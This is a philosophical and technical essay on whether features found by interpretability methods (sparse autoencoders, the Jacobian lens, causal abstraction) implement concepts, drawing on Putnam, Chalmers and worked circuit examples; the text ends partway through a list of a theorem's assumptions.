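# Can neural features be said to implement concepts? Causal criteria of implementation and the argument that syntax underdetermines semantics

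## What does it mean to say that a feature implements a concept?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, which produces something like a program that nobody wrote by hand and nobody has read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to understand this program by picking out parts of the network's internal activity, working out what they do, and naming them, often after concepts. They have reported internal features for sarcasm, deception, and the chemist Rosalind Franklin.

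Calling something a "deception feature" can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that some activity in the network increases when the text involves lying. A more ambitious reading is that the network has the concept of deception, and that the concept is located in this activity. The verb "implement" is closer to the ambitious reading. It comes from the theory of computation, where a physical system implements an abstract computation if the system's states, and the causal relations among them, correspond to the steps of the computation. So a feature implements a concept if it plays the role inside the network that the concept plays in some computation over concepts. Philosophers of mind have long worried about claims like this, because two people could agree on every cause and effect inside a system and still disagree about what its states mean.

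### From activations to labelled features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, called its activations. A list of $D$ numbers is also an arrow in a space of $D$ dimensions, and researchers mostly think of activations this way.

A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so no single label fits it. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual explanation, known as the superposition hypothesis: the network represents more things than it has dimensions, so it spreads each of them over many neurons. A direction is therefore a better unit than a neuron. If $v$ is a vector of length one, the product $v \cdot x$ measures how far the activation $x$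 extends along $v$, and $v$ may have small components on thousands of neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, though they interfere with each other somewhat.

To find the directions they train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

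$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that entry is on this input. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most entries can stay silent. $F$ is much larger than $D$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following sum small, on average over many activations:

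$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to account for each activation with only a few entries. Researchers call these entries features. Whether a differently trained SAE would return the same features is a separate problem. Neither formula includes anything about bridges or sarcasm, and a person or another language model adds those labels afterwards.

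### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known label of this kind dates from May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had a dictionary of about 34 million entries, although 65% never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionary may therefore have missed a fair amount of the network's activity.

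The SAE appears to have found features that individual neurons would not have shown. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. When the researchers inspected 50 neurons and 50 features by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts, while the features looked much cleaner.

To label entry number 31,164,353, the researchers first ranked texts by how strongly they activated it. The top texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggested the label. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly a thousand activations on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the label very well, while weaker ones extended to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments in general.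 The entry also activated on pictures of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.

All of this concerns what makes the feature fire. The researchers used steering to learn what the feature does. They held the entry at ten times its highest recorded value while the model answered prompts unrelated to bridges, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic announced a public demonstration of the steered model, it wrote that one of the features was "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge".

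The steering result gives the label some support. The label was based only on contexts in which the feature was active, yet it correctly predicted what would happen when someone switched the feature on in contexts where it had been inactive. But the feature was set to ten times its maximum activation, a state the network doesn't reach on its own, and Grindrod calls the exercise somewhat artificial for that reason. Templeton and colleagues also chose this feature, and three others shown beside it, because the interpretations were straightforward. And they could not properly measure how reliably the feature fires when a text *is* about the bridge, which is the converse of their scoring test.

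*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the work, objects that once weak activations are counted, the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, so a name taken from the strongest examples is falsely reassuring. Templeton and colleagues had a partial answer, which is that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. If the label is meant to explain behaviour, that is a decent reason to care most about the strong activations, but it does not make "Golden Gate Bridge" an accurate description of when the feature fires.

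### Starting from the word

Claims of the same kind now rest on more controlled interventions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, work in the opposite order from an SAE. They begin with the label, a single token in the model's vocabulary, and look for the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token at some point. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

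$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change in the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ has on the final layer, at the same position or any later one ($t' \geq t$). Averaging over a thousand prompts separates an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word from effects specific to one context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

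In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answered 8. The lens showed the word "spider" at intermediate layers, although it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two values and left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6.

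Across 50 such two-step prompts, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the swap made the matching answer the model's top answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by about 17 percent in the median case. This counts against the explanation that the "ant" direction simply has some "6" mixed into it, because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

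The researchers then tested one swap on many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the different computations all draw on one shared representation. But across countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures clustered where the original word had been only weakly present, so the model may do small-number arithmetic in another format that the lens doesn't detect.

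### Vehicles, contents and concepts

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that brings philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, collects examples from well-known papers. In one of these papers, "feature" refers both to things inside the network that weights connect and to things in a picture, such as a dog's head. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents. In the 2024 case, the vehicle is activity along a certain direction in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the content, if the label is right, is a bridge.

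We can sort vehicles without taking a view on their contents. A typesetter can sort the letters of a script she can't read by shape alone. Similarly, we can count two states of a network as the same type because they lie along the same direction, or because the rest of the network reacts to them in the same way. Philosophers call this syntactic individuation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Position*, where they define a feature as just a subspace of the activation space and treat whether it means anything as a further question that needs further evidence. "Entry 31,164,353" is a syntactic name in this sense, whereas "Golden Gate Bridge feature" also says what the feature represents.

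A vehicle needs more than content to be a concept. Philosophers disagree about what else it needs, but one common requirement is that a thinker be able to use the same concept in many different thoughts. Someone who could think of France only when asked for its capital would hardly have the concept of France. The swap from "France" to "China" bears fairly directly on this requirement, at least for countries.

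Concepts also combine. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, a different thought made from the same concepts. Gareth Evans made this a general requirement on thinkers, which he called the generality constraint. There is less evidence that features combine in this way. Templeton and colleagues point out that a network might pick out New York City by activating "large non-capital city" together with "in New York state". This is a kind of combination, but it only adds descriptions together and wouldn't distinguish the chaser from the chased. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, since a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how they are related.

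It must also be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Somebody who sees the Bay Bridge through fog and thinks "there's the Golden Gate" has made a mistake. When the bridge feature fires weakly at some other San Francisco landmark, that is also a mistake if the feature means the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it means something like "famous sights of San Francisco, that bridge above all".

Another feature from the 2024 work fires on misspelled variables, division by zero and other faults in program code, but not on the same misspellings in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues forced it on while the model was processing correct code, the model produced an error message. If the feature means "there is a bug here", the researchers induced a false representation, but if it means "an error message comes next", what it represented came true. The causes and effects in the experiment are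 the same on both readings, but only the first reading involves an error. Researchers therefore cannot identify errors from the experiment first and then use them to work out what the feature means.

### Three claims that a label can make

Labeling an internal state X may mean only that the state carries information about X. This is the statistical claim that knowing the state $h$ changes the probability that X is present, so that $p(X \mid h) \neq p(X)$. Activating examples and label scores provide direct evidence about this claim. The claim is weak, however, because a system can carry information without using it. For example, tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree does not use the rings as a record of it.

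A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. Observation can't establish this, because the observed state might only correlate with another state that causes the behaviour. Testing the claim requires changing the state $h$ to $\tilde{h}$ and comparing the resulting behaviour $y$, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, with the behaviour without the change. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the gap with refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. Being able to predict refusal from a layer's activity shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents it there.

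In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a representation carried the same information across tasks, but the model used it for only some of them. They gave the model passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates across tasks. Then they swapped it for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence planted in the text. The experiment covered only eight passages, though the split between tasks was nearly complete. The network must have been using information about the language to continue the passage, but it wasn't getting that information from this vehicle. A claim about use therefore has to specify both a vehicle and a task.

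The strongest claim is that the state has X as its content, meaning that it is *about* X and is correct or incorrect depending on how things stand with X. The labels suggest this claim, and anyone who says that a network has a concept needs it. Successful intervention may not establish it. In the spider example, the "spider" direction is by construction the one that disposes the model to produce the word "spider". The state could be about the animal, or it could be about the word, if the network has learned that "ant" goes with "6" in sentences about legs. Williams and colleagues raise the general question by asking what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

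Joshi and colleagues argue that neither label scores nor interventions establish what a feature means. They say this requires counterfactual evidence about what the model would have done on the same input had the state been different. But counterfactual evidence is still evidence about causes. More of it might distinguish the animal from the word, or the bug from the error message, and still leave some other pair of contents that fit equally well.

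The difficulty is in moving from how a state is used to what it means. Even if a network uses a state exactly as a computation with the concept X would require, it may not follow that the state means X, for two different reasons. First, it may be unsettled which internal states the network has and which computation they carry out, in which case there is no definite state whose meaning we can ask about. Second, the states, the computation and every causal relation may be settled while the meaning is still open.

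## What does it take for a network to implement a computation?

The earliest answer came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the 1960s he proposed that a physical system performs a computation if some function $f$ maps each state of the system to a state of the computation and preserves the transitions between states. Whenever the computation goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, a system in a state that $f$ maps to $s_1$ must go into a state that $f$ maps to $s_2$. Philosophers now call this the simple mapping account. *Computation in Context* (2024) gives two reasons to like it: it relies only on the well-understood idea of a structure-preserving map, and it fits many kinds of computational model. But such functions are very easy to find, so the account sets a very low bar for implementation.

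### Rocks, walls and buckets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature $T$ to $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$. Take a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that always switches from one to the other. If $f$ sends $T$ and $T+2$ to 0, and $T+1$ and $T+3$ to 1, then the rock has just run 0101, as the machine would. But by the same standard it has also run a traffic light, and a machine that halts after one step:

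| Rock | Switching machine | Traffic light | Halting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 0 | red | running |
| $T+1$ | 1 | green | halted |
| $T+2$ | 0 | amber | halted |
| $T+3$ | 1 | red | halted |

We can make another column by writing the state labels from any run of any machine next to the temperatures and letting $f$ map each temperature to the label beside it. This fails only if the same temperature appears twice with different labels.

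In 1988 Putnam argued, against his own earlier view of the mind, that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed table of which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam argued that the complete physical state of an ordinary object never repeats, because radiation from natural clocks is always reaching it. He then took an arbitrary object between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that has to go through ABABABA. He divided the period into seven one-minute stages, $s_1$ to $s_7$, and defined physical state $a$ as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and $b$ as being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$. The object goes through $abababa$, so Putnam concluded that it implements the automaton. The same argument works for any other ordinary object and any other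 finite-state automaton.

Putnam argued that if having a mind is a matter of running the right program, then a rock has a mind, and he took this to refute the idea that minds are programs. He made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock does not respond to questions. He argued that a system with the right outputs for its inputs implements *every* automaton that gives the same outputs for those inputs, however different the automata are internally. Even this limited claim, if true, would be fatal to interpretability, because researchers examine a network's internals to tell apart programs that would give the same answers.

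John Searle argued for a similar conclusion, in less detail, in 1990 and 1992. He said that his wall, on a suitable interpretation, was running the word processor WordStar, and concluded that whether something computes depends on the observer. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, credits an early version of the argument to Ian Hinckfuss, who suggested in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun could count as having the functional organisation of a human being.

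### Reliable transitions and separate parts

Chalmers objects that $f$ records only what the object happened to do, such as a rock at temperature $T$ cooling down in the evening. For an object to implement the step from A to B, it must be true that if it were in a state that maps to A, it would go into one that maps to B, in all or nearly all circumstances. The automaton's table may also contain steps that this run never used, say from C to D. These need physical counterparts too, but Putnam's construction reproduces only one trace of the automaton. Chalmers doesn't argue that "in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" is just a list rather than a real physical state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective boundary between natural and unnatural states that would rule it out.

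Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers with a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system implements such a trace. Chalmers could grant this. Whether a trace could be enough for a mind is a hard question, but it is clearly not enough to explain a language model, because researchers also want to know what the model would do on other inputs.

Chalmers himself shows that the demand for reliable transitions is much easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that steps through a series of distinct states no matter what happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays wherever someone sets it. Write $[i, j]$ for clock reading $i$ and dial position $j$. With the dial at 1, the rock goes through $[1,1]$, $[2,1]$, $[3,1]$ and so on, and $f$ can map these to a run of the automaton from its starting state.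 If that run never reaches C, let $f$ map $[1,2]$ to C, $[2,2]$ to the state that follows C, and so on, adding a new dial position whenever a state remains uncovered. Every step in the table then has a reliable physical counterpart, including the steps that never occur. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

Adding inputs helps less than one would hope. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first machine is given a dial and a memory that records every input so far, each history of inputs has its own physical state. The mapping $f$ can send that state to the state the prime tester would have reached after the same history. The first machine therefore implements the prime tester, even though all of the arithmetic is in $f$.

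Chalmers's solution is to divide each state into components. In a combinatorial state automaton (CSA), a state is a list $[S^1, S^2, \ldots, S^n]$, like the squares on the tape of a Turing machine. A rule for each component determines its next value from the inputs and the current values of all the components. A physical system implements a CSA if its states divide into matching components, each in a separate physical region, and every combination of component values reliably causes the next combination that the rules require.

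This test is far stricter. An automaton with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each has $10^{1000}$ states, and each must lead to the correct one of $10^{1000}$ possible successors. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do this at less than one in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$. Some systems that don't really implement the computation still pass. If every component keeps a full copy of the whole previous state, a mapping like the one for the prime tester works again. But such a system grows absurdly fast, since one with three components triples in size at each step and is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after a hundred steps.

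A system can still implement more than one computation. Chalmers's computer was running a text editor and a clock at the same time, along with many simpler processes inside each, and he sees no harm in this as long as very few systems implement any given complex CSA. Shagrir is more concerned, because if running the right automaton is enough for a mind, a system that implements two such automata at once might have two minds. Chalmers accepts that consequence for a computer running two sufficiently advanced programs. For interpretability, this means the claim that a network implements an algorithm can be objectively true even if the network also implements others.

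Chalmers deliberately left what a state represents out of these conditions. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) he writes that "computations are specified syntactically, not semantically". A Turing machine with a random table of instructions has no sensible interpretation, yet someone could build it, and we would need to be able to say what counts as building it correctly. He also thinks philosophers understand meaning too poorly to use it in a definition meant to help explain minds. Systems that implement the same computation may all share some content, but that has to follow from the account, not be assumed in it. Others disagree, including Jerry Fodor, whose slogan was "no computation without representation". On accounts like his, a process that isn't about anything is not a computation.

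Chalmers was less happy with the requirement that components occupy separate physical regions. Computers with virtual memory violate it, since they store the same value in different places at different times. But if arbitrary overlapping states could serve as components, any system that implements the unstructured version of an automaton would also implement the structured one, and the CSA would add no constraint. Components therefore need some kind of independence, but Chalmers left open how much. This question is unavoidable for neural networks, because they spread what they represent over many neurons.

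### Matching interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) keeps Chalmers's idea that the implementing system's causal structure mirrors the computation, but restates it in terms of interventions, which interpretability researchers already perform on networks.

A causal model $\mathcal{M} = (\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$ consists of a set of variables $\mathbf{V}$, each with its possible values, and a mechanism $\mathcal{F}_X$ for each variable $X$, which is a function that computes the value of $X$ from the values of other variables. If the dependencies contain no loops, we can start from the inputs and compute everything else in order. $\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{M})$ is the resulting assignment of a value to every variable. A neural network is already a causal model, whose variables are its activations and whose weights determine the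 mechanisms. Researchers have to describe a brain as a causal model before they can ask what it implements.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants. Those variables then keep their assigned values whatever happens upstream, while everything downstream responds as usual.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the detailed model, such as a network, and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler one, such as an algorithm. To compare them we need a map $\tau$ that turns values of the variables in $\mathcal{L}$ into values of the variables in $\mathcal{H}$, and a map $\omega$ that turns interventions on $\mathcal{L}$ into interventions on $\mathcal{H}$. The maps may be undefined in places, but together they must cover everything in $\mathcal{H}$. They form an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention $i$ in the permitted set,

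$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the two always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts what would happen in the network under every intervention that the algorithm's variables can express, and also when nobody intervenes.

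Exact transformation is very general, and *constructive abstraction* is a stricter version of it. Each variable $X$ of the algorithm has its own group of variables $\Pi_X$ in the network, no two groups overlap, and a function $\pi_X$ maps the group's values to a value of $X$. The formula must then hold for interventions that set whole groups. These groups of neurons are similar to Chalmers's separate regions.

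### The circuit and the small network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that David Premack introduced in 1983 to study abstract thought in animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, each pair either the same or different, and has to judge whether this relation is the same in both pairs. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a circle and a smiling face with a frowning one. It is "no" for two diamonds and a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can.

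An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. With objects coded as 0 or 1, each comparison is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

$$B_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \quad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \quad C = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. It is a simplified version of an example in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, where the general theory is set out. The first hidden layer takes differences within each pair of inputs:

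$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The second hidden layer combines these values:

$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \qquad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$$

$$k_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad k_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4)$$

The output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4)$$

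Geiger, Harding and Icard print the weights on $k_3$ and $k_4$ as $+0.99$, but the example works only if they are negative. With positive weights, the network would output "no" when both pairs differ.

The circuit's inputs correspond to the network's inputs. $B_1$ corresponds to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer, and $B_2$ to the other two. Each is 1 if its two neurons have equal values and 0 if they don't. $C$ corresponds to the output, and is 1 if $y \leq 0$. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

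Take the input $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, where both pairs differ. The four differences are $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros. The first two neurons are now unequal, and so are the last two, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 0. At the second layer, the first neuron receives $1 + 0 - 0 - 1 = 0$, the second also receives 0, and the other two receive 1 each. The output neuron receives $-0.99 - 0.99 = -1.98$, which becomes 0, so the answer is "yes". If we change the second input to 1, the first pair matches and the answer should switch to "no":

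| | Both pairs differ | Only the second pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| Input $\mathbf{x}$ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) |
| First hidden layer | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Output $y$ | 0 | 0.01 |
| $B_1, B_2$ in the circuit | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $C$ in the circuit | 1 | 0 |

Agreement on inputs is only agreement in behaviour, which the lazy zero machine and the prime tester also had. To test the middle of the network, we can run it on $(1, 1, 0, 1)$ again but set the first two hidden neurons to $(1, 0)$, their values on $(1, 0, 0, 1)$. This is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on another input. The first hidden layer becomes $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, and the network outputs 0, which means "yes", although the correct answer for this input is still "no". The corresponding intervention in the circuit sets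 $B_1$ to 0 while $B_2$ is also 0, which makes $C$ equal 1, so the circuit predicts the network's mistake.

We can also check every case at once. Let $d_1$ be the sum of the first two hidden neurons and $d_2$ the sum of the other two. Working through the weights gives

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\,|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\,\big)$$

On inputs of 0 and 1, each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The output $y$ is 0 if the sums are equal and 0.01 otherwise. It therefore depends on the first hidden layer only through the two facts that $B_1$ and $B_2$ record, no matter how the layer got into its state.

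This holds only for states that the network can reach. Suppose someone sets the first two hidden neurons to 5 each while the second pair matches. The first two are equal, so $B_1$ is 1 by the rule above, and the circuit predicts "yes". But $d_1$ is 10, so the network's output is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, which means "no". No input produces such a state, because at least one of the two neurons is always 0, and $\pi_{B_1}$ must be undefined there. Interchange interventions, unlike the steering of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, avoid this problem by using only values that some input produces.

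Trained networks rarely fit an algorithm this perfectly. Swaps such as "spider" for "ant" often failed, whereas the equation for exact transformation allows no failures. Approximate versions of the theory cover such cases, but a more complicated algorithm that copies the network's errors will fit better than the simpler one. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the more complicated algorithm, though they think the simpler one may still explain more.

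### Looking along other directions

The small network fits the circuit so well because someone designed it to. Training does not usually give each comparison its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which some of them trained networks on Premack's task. The networks could handle objects that were not in the training data, but the researchers found no groups of hidden neurons that matched the circuit's variables. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer.

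A rotation can make this difference even though it adds nothing to the network. Suppose two quantities $u$ and $v$, one for each comparison, are stored in two neurons as

$$n_1 = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Changing either neuron alone changes both quantities, so no grouping of neurons will separate them. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, $u$ lies along one axis and $v$ along the other. Adding about 0.71 to both neurons then raises $u$ by 1 and leaves $v$ unchanged. The swap of "spider" for "ant" likewise changed activity along directions rather than in single neurons.

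Geiger and colleagues call an invertible re-description of this kind a translation. They say that a system $\mathcal{L}$ implements a computation $\mathcal{H}$ if some translation $\tau$ from a permitted class $\mathcal{C}$ turns $\mathcal{L}$ into a model $\tau(\mathcal{L})$ that has $\mathcal{H}$ as a constructive abstraction. This definition relaxes Chalmers's requirement that components occupy separate regions, because the components only have to be separate after translation. How much it relaxes the requirement depends on which translations $\mathcal{C}$ permits.

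With a generous class, the results can be strange. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for Premack's task. In this one, $D_1$ compares the first pair, $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and $C$ copies $D_2$. Nothing depends on $D_1$, and no variable compares the second pair. Now define

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$$

This translation turns the second circuit into the first, and it is invertible because $\mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$ recovers $D_2$. So if $\mathcal{C}$ allows the translation, the second circuit implements an algorithm that compares each pair separately.

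In the first circuit, setting $B_1$ to 1 means fixing one variable. To get the same effect in the second, we have to fix $D_1$ at 1 and also replace the mechanism of $D_2$ with one that depends only on $A_3$ and $A_4$. This intervention adds the missing gate for comparing the second pair, just as the mapping supplied the missing arithmetic for the prime tester.

Geiger and colleagues agree that it feels wrong to say that the second circuit implements the first. They attribute this feeling to our standards for good explanations and are inclined to keep the permissive definition, because any translation guarantees that someone who can perform the interventions can control the system in the algorithm's terms. On their view, the second circuit does implement the algorithm, but saying so explains little, since it wouldn't help us predict how the circuit would perform on a new version of the task.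 This position is consistent, but it makes "implements" cover much more than researchers mean when they say they have found an algorithm in a network. By a theorem of Sutter and colleagues (2025), it covers nearly everything if there is no limit on $\mathcal{C}$.

Most interpretability research on language models assumes that linear translations, such as rotations, are sufficient, and allowing only these would exclude the second circuit. But it might also exclude real cases. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Some of these networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's order of magnitude, so that several symbols were nested like the layers of an onion. No linear translation separates them. Geiger and colleagues know of no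 such case in a pretrained large language model.

These difficulties do not affect the small hand-built network, which needs no translation and matches the circuit exactly. The last two neurons of its first hidden layer play the same causal role that $B_2$ plays in the circuit, under every intervention expressible in the circuit's variables. But the definition does not depend on $B_2$ standing for "these two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and they need a further argument to derive the meaning of $B_2$ from them.

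Other meanings would fit the circuit just as well. $C$ is 1 exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1. An engineer who found this circuit in communications equipment would call it a parity checker, a device for catching errors in transmitted data, and would say that $B_2$ shows whether the last two bits contain an even number of ones. The engineer and the psychologist would agree about every mechanism in the circuit and the result of every intervention on it.

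## Can interventions show which computation a network implements?

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain's activity and can change even less of it. With a language model, researchers can record every activation and set any of them to any value. Geiger and colleagues point out that students of the mind have only been able to imagine such access. If the causal facts about a system settle which computation it carries out, interpretability researchers should be able to find the answer, because they can collect all the data they need.

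The second circuit for Premack's task, which Geiger and colleagues call $\mathcal{M}^*$, already poses a problem. Its variable $D_2$ computes the whole answer in one step, so $\mathcal{M}^*$ implements the XNOR circuit only if we allow the translation $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$.

### Setting a variable that the circuit does not have

The natural first step in looking for $B_1$ in $\mathcal{M}^*$ is to change $D_1$, since the two are equal. Take the input $(1, 1, 0, 1)$, where the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". Setting $B_1$ to 0 in the XNOR circuit changes the answer to "yes", but setting $D_1$ to 0 in $\mathcal{M}^*$ changes nothing else.

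To get the right effect we have to interfere with $D_2$ as well, and the translation determines how. $D_2$ must equal $\mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$. If $B_1$ is 0, then $D_2$ has to be 1 exactly when $B_2$ is 0, which is when the second pair differs. So we fix $D_1$ at 0 and replace the mechanism of $D_2$ with an XOR gate on $A_3$ and $A_4$, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ. We can work out the other cases in the same way:

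| In the XNOR circuit | In $\mathcal{M}^*$ |
|---|---|
| Set $B_1$ to 0 | Fix $D_1$ at 0 and make $D_2 = \mathrm{XOR}(A_3, A_4)$ |
| Set $B_1$ to 1 | Fix $D_1$ at 1 and make $D_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)$ |
| Set $B_2$ to 0 | Leave $D_1$ alone and make $D_2 = \mathrm{XOR}(A_1, A_2)$ |
| Set $B_2$ to 1 | Leave $D_1$ alone and make $D_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2)$ |

(Geiger and colleagues print the operations for setting $B_1$ to 1 as the ones for setting it to 0, which contradicts their own translation.)

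On any single input, changing $B_1$ while leaving $B_2$ alone means flipping both $D_1$ and $D_2$. Since $C$ copies $D_2$, the output flips because the experimenter flipped $D_2$. The output therefore always matches the XNOR circuit's prediction, even though $D_1$ has no effect on it. The translation also works in reverse, so if we allow it, the XNOR circuit implements $\mathcal{M}^*$ too.

The dispute is about which operation should be called "setting $B_1$ to 0". We can't resolve it with more experiments on the circuit, because everybody can agree about what each operation does to $\mathcal{M}^*$.

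### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the same thing can happen with almost any network. They allow a separate translation at each layer, which can be any invertible function $\phi$ from the layer's activations to an equal number of new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets coordinates of its own. To perform an interchange intervention, we translate the activations $h_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{source}}$ that two inputs produce, replace one variable's coordinates in the first with those from the second, and translate the mixture back:

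$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{mix}(\phi(h_{\mathrm{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\mathrm{source}}))\big)$$

The network then carries on from $h'$. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
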